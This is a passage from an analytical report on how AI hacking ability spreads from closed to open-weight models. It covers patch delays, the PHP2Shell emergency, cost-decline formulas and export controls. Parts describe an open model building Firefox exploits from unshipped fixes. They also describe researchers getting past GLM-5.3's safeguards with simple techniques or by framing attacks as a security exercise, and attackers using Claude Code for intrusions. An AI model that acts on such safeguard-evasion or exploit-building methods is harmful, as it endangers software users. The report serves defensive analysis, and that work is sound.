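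Moonshot published K3.1 Pro deliberately. It announced the date in advance, and it knew how well the model wrote exploits because it had removed some hacking material from the training data and measured the effect. It argued that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. It also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If Moonshot keeps to that standard, the closed developers partly set its timetable, because when they put a stronger model on sale sooner, Moonshot can publish one of its own sooner.

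## What defenders did with the time, and whether misuse followed

Defenders had up to seven months to repair software before anyone could download a model with hacking ability like Mythos Preview's. How much that helped depends on how long repairs take. Somebody has to find the flaw, report it to the software's maintainers, write a fix and release it in a new version. Then everyone who runs the software has to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than it has the other steps.

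### Where repairs get stuck

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, roughly the same share as before. That share amounts to some 1,400 flaws in 2026, while for the 2025 total it would be fewer than 700. Defenders don't know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

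Project Glasswing's defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Fixes have come much more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws. The list marked 217 as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, so about 4% were listed as fixed. If maintainers made all 217 fixes in the seven months after April, they averaged about 30 a month, and at that pace the rest would take 13 years. The list may be out of date, since maintainers can fix a flaw without telling Anthropic. The total is also a poor measure of the remaining danger if maintainers fixed the worst flaws first.

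Sorting the reports takes time too. The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that PHP's security team had published 15 flaws since 1 July. Over the same period, the team worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team check and group reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

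The last step, installing the fix, depends on millions of people who may not know they need to do anything. A programmer who writes as jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that AI can now find and fix flaws faster than people can, and that "the hard remaining part is deploying the fixes".

### Turning published fixes into attacks

Publishing a fix can help attackers if users don't get it immediately. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, adds security fixes to Firefox's public source code before it ships the version that contains them. It describes them as ordinary improvements, but anyone who recognises one as a security fix learns where the current version is weak. Exploiting this gap used to take a lot of time and expertise, or access to a restricted model.

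*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), written for Epoch AI, tested whether an open-weight model could use such fixes to build an attack. Cornelißen (2026) describes the design in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*. The model, GLM-5.3, received a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day Mozilla released that version. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and then left it to work without help. Its goal was to create a web page that would copy a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

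The model succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

A criminal starting from nothing would need more than $1,000. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, mostly on preliminary tests and on building a realistic offline copy of the browser's environment. But someone who had paid for that preparation once could reuse it against every new version.

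The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the same approach should now be harder. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on those as well. They presented the task to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. The researchers make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

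Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. A fix that enters the public code just after one update is public for seven days before it ships in the next. An attacker who needs between 12 hours and two days to build an exploit then has five days or more to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and spending less time testing them in trial versions. However, a hurried update may break something.

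### The PHP emergency

On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password.

A PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of these vulnerabilities in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it then, and every proposed fix risked breaking other software or creating new problems. The security team worked by consensus, could not agree, and repeatedly stopped and restarted work. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". A scan with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026 evidently didn't make the danger clear. On 11 August, the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day.

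The dates show where the time went. From the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April to the release of the fixes was 197 days:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Before Calif's audit began on 30 July | 114 |
| From the start of the audit to the report of a working attack | 12 |
| From that report to the release of the fixes | 71 |

The fixes therefore came two weeks before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were due. More than half of the time had passed when the audit started. If the audit had started three weeks later and everything else had taken as long, the fixes would have come after the weights were due.

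The largest web hosts received the fixes before the public did. The flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online on 20 October, the day before the public release, and Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) reports that technical details leaked as well. But at least one attacker had known earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October. That attacker had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

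Attackers acted before people had time to update. The security firm GreyNoise runs decoy servers that record attacks. Its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) dates the first related scan to 08:36 UTC on 21 October, about five hours before the first flaw's official entry appeared. Meanwhile, website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

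By 28 October GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts. Two had succeeded, both from the same address that morning. The security researcher Adel Karimi had recorded 35 successes on his own decoys by 26 October, but he had set them up to make the attack easy. On the afternoon of 28 October there was still no known public report of a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Another security firm, Palo Alto Networks, had linked a breach at a European government agency to the flaws and then retracted the claim.

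Two days later, the Israeli security firm Dream said that a suspected China-linked group had taken over 25 servers on 25 October, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes how the group narrowed a list of about 19,000 exposed firewalls to 240 and broke into about a tenth of those. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, gives the number as 24. The firewalls ran PHP 8.0, but the PHP project's fixes covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5, so the owners had to depend on the firewall's maker for an update.

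The mass break-ins that many experts feared did not happen in the first week. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits both the early distribution of fixes and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, and thinks "we got lucky". Nobody can say how much each contributed. The flaws may not stay difficult to exploit. The head of Trail of Bits, a security firm, says the firm has built an exploit that works reliably on ordinary server setups, though it has not released the exploit.

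Many servers also remain exposed. Many run outdated versions of PHP (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). A related flaw became public on 23 October, and PHP was still preparing the fix 27 days later, on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

### Whether open models have caused serious harm

There is little public evidence of serious harm from open-weight language models. The best candidate is the attack on the 25 servers, which involved tools for both open-weight and closed models. Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code on the attackers' machines, along with an AI hacking program set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped to write them. These findings don't show which model did what. The attackers may have paid for DeepSeek's and Moonshot's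 services instead of running the weights themselves, and a state-linked group might have been able to carry out the attack without AI.

Earlier cases were smaller. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used one of Alibaba's open Qwen models to generate its commands, and linked it with moderate confidence to a Russian state hacking group. A month later the security firm ESET said it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

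Misuse of closed models has a longer record. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work in that campaign.

The comparison is unfair to closed models, however. Anthropic could describe these campaigns, and ban the accounts, because they passed through its own systems. Attacks with downloaded models leave no such record. Until mid-2026, attackers also had reason to prefer closed models, which were better at hacking. That advantage is smaller now, and the safeguards on closed models give attackers a reason to switch to downloadable ones. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts,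 using simple techniques that never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, but Epoch's researchers also reported weak safeguards, meeting no resistance when they used GLM-5.3.

A few weeks before the PHP emergency, Nathan Lambert, who usually defends open models, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos had got out in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. He reconsiders this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) and largely stands by it, but admits to being nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" was a poor word for an expensive change that AI is forcing on the whole software industry. He also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox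 exploit, for example, does nothing until a victim opens the attacker's page.

Lambert is right that predictions of immediate disaster look exaggerated so far, but the release of GLM-5.3 is weak evidence about what would have happened in April. By the time its weights came out, defenders had spent months using restricted models to find and fix flaws. In April, maintainers had barely begun to patch the flaws Mythos Preview had found, and the people who fixed PHP would not discover the attack on it for another four months. The month after GLM-5.3's release may have been quiet partly because defenders had this head start.

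Open models also help defenders. Besides Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents, The Next Web mentions open models from Cisco that search code for flaws. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His argument applies best to defenders like Hugging Face, which has its own engineers and can change its systems in a day. A hospital that depends on a supplier for updates gains much less from the same model.

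### Why six months may be enough for a patch and not for a vaccine

A window of about six months for defenders fits the measured lag in hacking. For comparison, we can assume that defenders against biological attacks also had 183 days.

The PHP project took 71 days from the first report of a working attack to the release of a fix, which would leave 112 days to install it. If administrators update half of the remaining vulnerable servers every *h* days, the share still vulnerable after *t* days is

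2^(−*t*/*h*).

About 8% of servers would still be vulnerable when the window closed if *h* = 30, and 42% if *h* = 90. These values of *h* are assumptions, but they show that a patch can protect most users within six months and still leave many targets.

Vaccines are much slower. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December, which was exceptionally fast. About half of the world's people had received a dose by November 2021. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, wants to cut the time from genome to authorised vaccine to 100 days. The last column is based on the assumptions that CEPI succeeds and that vaccinating people takes as long as it did for Covid-19.

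| | PHP fix | Covid-19 vaccine | Vaccine in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready for use | Day 71 | Day 326 | Day 100 |
| Time left in a six-month window | 112 days | None (143 days late) | 83 days |
| Half of servers or people protected | Day 101 to 161 | About day 660 | About day 434 |

Even this comparison understates how long a vaccine takes, because it includes only the time after scientists have the genome. Defenders who knew that a model could help someone make a pathogen would still not know which pathogen to expect. Vaccine developers may therefore have nothing to work on until people are ill, whereas software defenders can use the dangerous model itself to look for the flaws that attackers would find.

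Defenders against biological attacks therefore need measures that work against many pathogens, and these take a long time to put in place for other reasons. Stockpiles of masks and drugs need money, factories and regular replacement. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, but this helps only if most companies take part. The US government published voluntary guidance for these companies in 2010. It didn't issue rules requiring federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen orders until 2024, and a year later the White House ordered the rules rewritten.

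Whether defenders will soon need such measures depends on how much AI helps people who lack training. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was more willing to answer sensitive biology questions, but this doesn't show how much it would help such people, because even a correct answer doesn't guarantee success in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested the laboratory part directly by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone on tasks like those involved in producing a virus. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that chance easily explains. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

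Models help novices far more with computer-based biology problems than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to models were about four times as accurate on such problems as novices without it. A lack of practical skill seems to hold novices back, and written advice only partly makes up for it. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are far behind today's, and it provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the skill.

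DNA screening is the biological defence that most resembles software security. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past the programs DNA suppliers use to check orders. Suppliers updated the programs, which then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Six months could be enough for an update like that where screening already exists, but it would not be enough to persuade every DNA company in the world to start screening.

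## How much of the spread competition explains

Dangerous capabilities would spread even if developers ignored one another, because training a model to any fixed standard gets cheaper every year. In 2020 GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, as Pilz and colleagues note, Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that. A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's budget therefore had to wait about two years. Judging how much competition adds to this spread requires an estimate of how long that wait is today.

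### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

Training gets cheaper partly because chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Better training methods and better data also lower costs, because a model needs less computing to reach the same level.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a large developer, a medium-sized one and an individual, who all want some capability X. At first nobody can afford it. As costs fall, the large developer can afford it first, then the medium-sized one, and finally the individual (the access effect). Falling costs also let the large developer buy more performance with its budget (the performance effect), so by the time the individual has X, the large developer has something stronger.

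The leader's advantage would shrink if extra computing stopped improving models much. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expects this to happen, with "meek" models trained on modest budgets approaching the best ones. It has happened in narrow tasks such as reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and more spending could add almost nothing. There is little sign of this in general ability so far. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and open models were still 8 points behind in early 2026.

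Convergence between the leading model and its rivals matters mostly for defense, because it would remove the advantage of defenders who pay for the best model. A capability can spread without convergence, because an attacker only needs a model that has that capability, however far ahead the leader is.

### How long a follower has to wait

Suppose the leader spends *C* dollars to train the first model with a capability, and the cost then falls *k*-fold a year. After *t* years it is *C*/*k*ᵗ. A follower with 1/*r* of the leader's budget can afford it when

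*C*/*k*ᵗ = *C*/*r*, so *t* = ln *r* / ln *k*.

If both developers take equally long to train and release a model, *t* is also the gap between their releases.

A reasonable value for *r* is 10. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It also estimates that training GPT-5 took 11 times as much computing as training Kimi K2.5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

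The value of *k* is much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the computing needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts published estimates between 3 and 60. These estimates vary widely because developers rarely disclose how much computing they used, so researchers fit trends to a handful of models. One such trend implied a 30,000-fold fall in a year. Multiplying Ho's tenfold by 1.49 for cheaper chips gives *k* ≈ 15.

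Followers' budgets also grow. If a follower's budget rises *g*-fold a year, the wait becomes

*t* = ln *r* / (ln *k* + ln *g*).

Training costs at the frontier have been rising 3.5-fold a year. If followers keep up with that, then

*t* = 2.30 / (2.71 + 1.25) ≈ 0.58 years, or 7 months.

The table shows how the answer changes with the rate of software progress. Every row uses *r* = 10 and the same improvement in chips.

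| Yearly fall in computing needed | *k*, including chips | Wait with a fixed budget | Wait if the budget grows 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (bottom of Ho's range) | 3 | 25 months | 12 months |
| 3-fold (an older estimate, without fine-tuning) | 4.5 | 18 months | 10 months |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 15 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 50-fold (top of Ho's range) | 75 | 6 months | 5 months |

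### The price of using a model

A better-known figure appears to give *k* directly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

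But this is the price of running a finished model. A developer can make a capability much cheaper to run by training a small model to imitate a large one, and somebody still has to pay to train the large one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that such distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the fall in price may not carry over to real work.

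The price also includes the seller's profit. Roodman and Bye found that the price falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers can charge a premium until competition and better technology remove it. If so, a calculation meant to show what would happen without competition would include some of its effects. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove those effects by looking only at open models. It found that prices had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, but estimated only about 3-fold for open models after allowing for cheaper hardware.

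Putting 13 into the formula with a fixed budget gives a wait of 11 months, which is close to the 10 months in the table only by coincidence.

### Comparing the wait with the measured lag

Under Ho's best guess, and with growing budgets, falling costs alone would put a follower 7 months behind. Epoch measured open models at about 4 months behind in general ability in early 2026, and 6 to 7 months behind in hacking that October. Falling costs could therefore account for the whole lag in hacking, but open models matched the leading models' general ability about 3 months sooner than the formula predicts.

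Crediting competition with those three months would be a mistake, because the difference depends on the assumed rate of software progress. It nearly disappears if progress is 50-fold a year, because the formula then predicts five months, and it grows to eight months if progress is twofold.

Comparing predicted and measured lags can also be circular. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes progress at the frontier from catching up, meaning how quickly the computing needed to match an existing model falls. Catching up can be faster, because a follower can train on the leader's answers and already knows that the goal is reachable. Scher's data gave reductions of 16- to 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged them, and his overall estimate is 20-fold. Because that estimate already includes much of what imitation contributes, using it for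 *k* and finding no gap between the predicted and measured lags would not show that copying is unimportant.

Ho's tenfold figure has some of the same problem. He thinks much of the measured progress comes from better data, including data generated by other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute.

Another reason for a short lag is that some followers are more efficient. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released 93 days earlier. Epoch estimates that the R1 update took about an eighth as much computing. The formula would predict a wait of more than six months. But DeepSeek had published R1's base model in December 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, so it had done most of the computing without that model to copy. DeepSeek was probably already using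 its chips more efficiently. Ho concedes that his earlier work wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, and that correcting this might make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

Other errors make the formula underestimate how long followers take to catch up. Some methods save more computing in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the saving from replacing an older type of network with the transformer was 6.3-fold in a very small run and 26-fold in one 30 times larger. On that trend, a developer with a tenth of the computing would get only about two fifths of the saving. The experiments were millions of times smaller than the training of a leading model, so the exact fraction is unreliable. But if newer methods behave similarly, a follower with little computing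 waits longer than the table shows, and something else must be helping it keep up.

### The race also changes the formula's inputs

Even a perfect estimate of *k* would not describe a world without competition, because competition is one reason costs fall. Developers want models that are cheaper to run than their rivals', and chip makers want to outsell each other. *Small models, big threats* (2026) attributes the trend towards smaller, more capable models to market pressure, and warns that people with bad intentions will be able to run them on ordinary hardware.

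If costs fell only fivefold a year without a race, and budgets stayed fixed, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would wait 17 months instead of 7. Competition would then shorten the wait by ten months, even if no one copied a model or rushed a release. The fivefold figure is invented, and no study seems to have estimated the real one.

Competition among the leaders, by contrast, lengthens the wait, because it makes them spend more, which raises *r*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's annualised spending on computing and infrastructure reached nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. If leaders outspent followers by 30 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, the 7-month wait would rise to about 10 months. Defenders would not necessarily be safer, because the same spending would also make the dangerous capability appear sooner.

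### How competition slows the spread

Companies that compete on the quality of their models have a strong reason to keep their methods secret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that new methods were reaching other developers mainly through employees who changed jobs.

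The formula can show what secrecy is worth. If a follower's software is always *s* years behind the leader's, and software alone improves *a*-fold a year, then

*t* = (ln *r* + *s* ln *a*) / (ln *k* + ln *g*).

If *a* = 10 and the follower's methods are six months out of date, the wait grows from 7 months to 10.5. Secrecy adds 3.5 months rather than the full six because the follower's chips keep improving and its budget keeps growing.

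Commercial interest also explains some of the barriers to distillation described earlier, such as hidden reasoning and bans on suspicious accounts. A developer with no rivals would have less reason to put them in place. Google published the transformer design in 2017, years before chatbots threatened its search business, and every leading language model since has built on it.

A publicly funded project might publish more as well. University researchers usually do, as with the research behind Stable Diffusion. But governments have also run large research projects in secret, such as the Manhattan Project. A government that saw AI mainly as a weapon would probably share less than OpenAI does.

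Secrecy delays rivals only for a limited time. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one developer pulls ahead with an advance, and the others then work out what it did and catch up. Competition drives both the advance and the catching up. Rivals will spend more on discovering a secret method when it earns more for its owner.

Developers that release open models sometimes move towards closed releases. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba had recently done so, and that Meta had reportedly discussed dropping an open release of its largest Llama 4 model. Competition may therefore lead mainly the companies that are behind to release open models, which gives some protection against misuse as long as they stay behind.

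### Whether rivalry pays for defense

The performance effect gives defenders stronger models than most attackers have. Pilz and colleagues add that even if models stopped improving, a leader could run far more copies than an attacker with a small budget.

Supporters of competition can go further and argue that it produces these tools and gets them to defenders. Several companies selling security products should find more flaws than one would, and charge less. The PHP emergency gives this some support, because an audit in an OpenAI programme revealed a danger that a scan with Claude Mythos had not made clear. If only one company had run a programme, the flaw might have gone unfixed until somebody exploited it.

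It isn't clear how much of this depends on rivalry. Anthropic gave away much of its help through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI might have paid for audits without a competitor doing the same. The market also serves customers who can pay, whereas many of the servers still exposed to the PHP flaws run old software that nobody maintains.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

If competition drives open releases, they should follow rivals' launches more often than chance would produce. Chance alone produces a lot of them. Suppose two leading developers each release a model every 51 days, on unrelated schedules. A release on a random date then has a probability of

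1 − (1 − 7/51)² ≈ 26%

of falling in the week after one of theirs. A study would have to find a share well above that, and would need to leave out releases whose dates the developer had already announced. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

Companies' stated reasons are better evidence. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models when it published ERNIE 4.5 and, according to Epoch AI, cited DeepSeek as a reason. Because Baidu changed its policy and named a rival, its decision is harder to explain by falling costs than a release that merely came in the same week as others. But this shows only that competition affected Baidu. DeepSeek's own open models were already available, so Baidu's decision probably did little to speed the spread of capabilities.

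If competition speeds the spread, followers should lag further in fields with little commercial value, because falling costs should help them everywhere, while copying and hurried training should concentrate on skills that customers pay for. The closest example of such a field is Epoch's test of furniture assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months, compared with four in general ability. Competition would produce a longer lag like this, but seven months is also what the formula predicts from falling costs alone. The test also has only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, and open developers may be weaker at anything involving images.

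Hacking fits this pattern less neatly, because companies pay for security work, yet the lag there is longer than in general ability. Filters and the difficulty of the skill may both contribute. The difference between fields is easy to miss in news reports. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted this with Kimi K3's success on key benchmarks ten weeks later. K3's general scores did not refute him, because government testers found it far behind at building exploits.

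The most informative test would compare how far open models lag behind closed ones before and after developers tightened their defenses against distillation. If copying matters a great deal, that lag should grow once copying becomes harder. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that K3's strength already shows distillation contributed relatively little. K3 came out five months after Anthropic's accusations, but Anthropic didn't introduce its main restrictions on reusing hidden reasoning until the end of August, six weeks after K3's launch, so K3 can't be used to test their effect.

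In the first results since then, the lag shortened rather than lengthened. By Raschka's count, K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. But Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on sale eight weeks after the restrictions began, so it could have collected most of its training data before them. If a training run takes about three months, the first models trained entirely under the new defenses could not have appeared before December 2026. Even a longer lag among those models would be hard to attribute to the defenses, because Anthropic tightened them in the same autumn that the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres.

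## Export controls and other legal brakes

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the US government added model weights to the list of technology that companies need a licence to export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (single steps of arithmetic). Anyone sending such weights abroad would need a licence, whatever the destination.

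Officials expected to refuse most licence applications, except those for 18 friendly places such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in those places or in the United States did not need a licence if they met security requirements for storing the weights, but this exemption did not apply in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The controls also covered models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to American rules, but did not restrict access through an API.

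The bureau's reasoning resembled the argument for a defenders' window. Weights are easy to copy, so a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. Slowing the spread of weights would give officials time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before its weights reached the rest of the world.

### The exemptions

Published weights were exempt. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. People could also fine-tune a published model and keep the result private without a licence, unless they added a very large amount of training.

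The threshold could also rise. If *M* is the number of operations needed to match the most capable published model, using the most efficient published methods, then the category applied only above

threshold = max(10²⁶, *M*).

To give companies certainty, *M* would not fall when training methods improved.

The rule included a way to count operations. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to run the model and four to work out the corrections. For *N* weights and *D* tokens,

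operations = 6*ND*.

Suppose a company trains a closed model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens. The training takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the model needs a licence at first. The figures below for open models are also invented.

| Time | Operations needed to match the best open model | Threshold | Does the closed model need a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
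| Six months later, after a stronger open release | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | No |
| A year later, after a better training method | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | No |

The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the threshold as floating upwards with open models, but it would rise only if matching those models took more than 10²⁶ operations. If an open developer released a better model trained by an efficient method that needed half as many, the threshold would stay where it was and the closed model would still need a licence.

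The bureau measured capability with a mixture of common benchmarks, which was the bigger problem for defenders. Open models have trailed closed ones by about four months in general ability and by six to seven in hacking. A closed model could therefore have dropped out of the category two or three months before any open model matched it at hacking.

The bureau's rule also covered distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data from a single closed model, the developer had to add the operations used to train the closed model to its own model's total. This would have applied to few of the copiers that American companies have described. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported, at 10,000 tokens each, would come to 160 billion tokens. That is 0.8% of a 20-trillion-token training run, so a copier would have had to train on all of them more than twelve times to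 pass 10%. A copier that did pass 10% could still escape the rule by publishing its model's weights, which gave copiers with powerful models a small extra reason to release them openly.

*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the exemptions made 4E091 largely symbolic. That is fair about open releases and imitation, but too harsh about leaks. Developers that serve customers around the world keep copies of their weights in many data centres, and the security requirements would have applied to copies abroad. The requirements would not have applied to weights stored in the United States, which could also be stolen.

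### How the rule ended

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). The decision followed protests from industry and from American allies and partners, according to the same firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

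Most of the rule was about chips. By default, it limited licensed sales to each country outside the favoured group to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, though approved data centres could get more. The Commerce Department said in May that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The control on weights was dropped along with the rest of the rule.

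The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that it had never been enforced. The new rule removed 4E091 and did not replace it with another control on weights. Since nobody had to apply for a licence, there is no evidence of how well the category would have worked.

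The government can still act against a particular model. In June 2026 it ordered that foreign nationals be barred from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order was in some ways stricter than 4E091, which had not restricted API access and had exempted foreign employees of American companies.

### Chips as a brake on followers

The November rule does restrict the computing power that followers use for training. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop them from getting round the limits this way.

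Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points on the government's scale of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

That is plenty for running a model but not for training a leading one. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 assumed about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. With 760 chips of similar speed, the same run would take

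2,800,000 / 760 ≈ 3,700 hours ≈ 5 months.

V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6*ND* formula. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs 30 times as much computing and would take more than 12 years on the same chips.

Developers could try to rent smaller amounts of computing power in several places. The bureau counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to split up one large training run, but small experiments are easier to spread out. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this requirement. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February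 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster says some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable, so disputes are likely.

The rule is too recent to have had a measurable effect on new models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 article in The Business Times, gives the best indication of what it might do. According to its unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres.

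A capability that appears at a random point in a follower's release cycle has to wait half a cycle on average for the next release. If the cycle grows from 6 months to 12, the average wait rises from 3 months to 6, so defenders gain about 3 months. The earlier formula for falling costs gives a similar answer. If a follower loses half its computing power and everything else stays the same, its wait grows by

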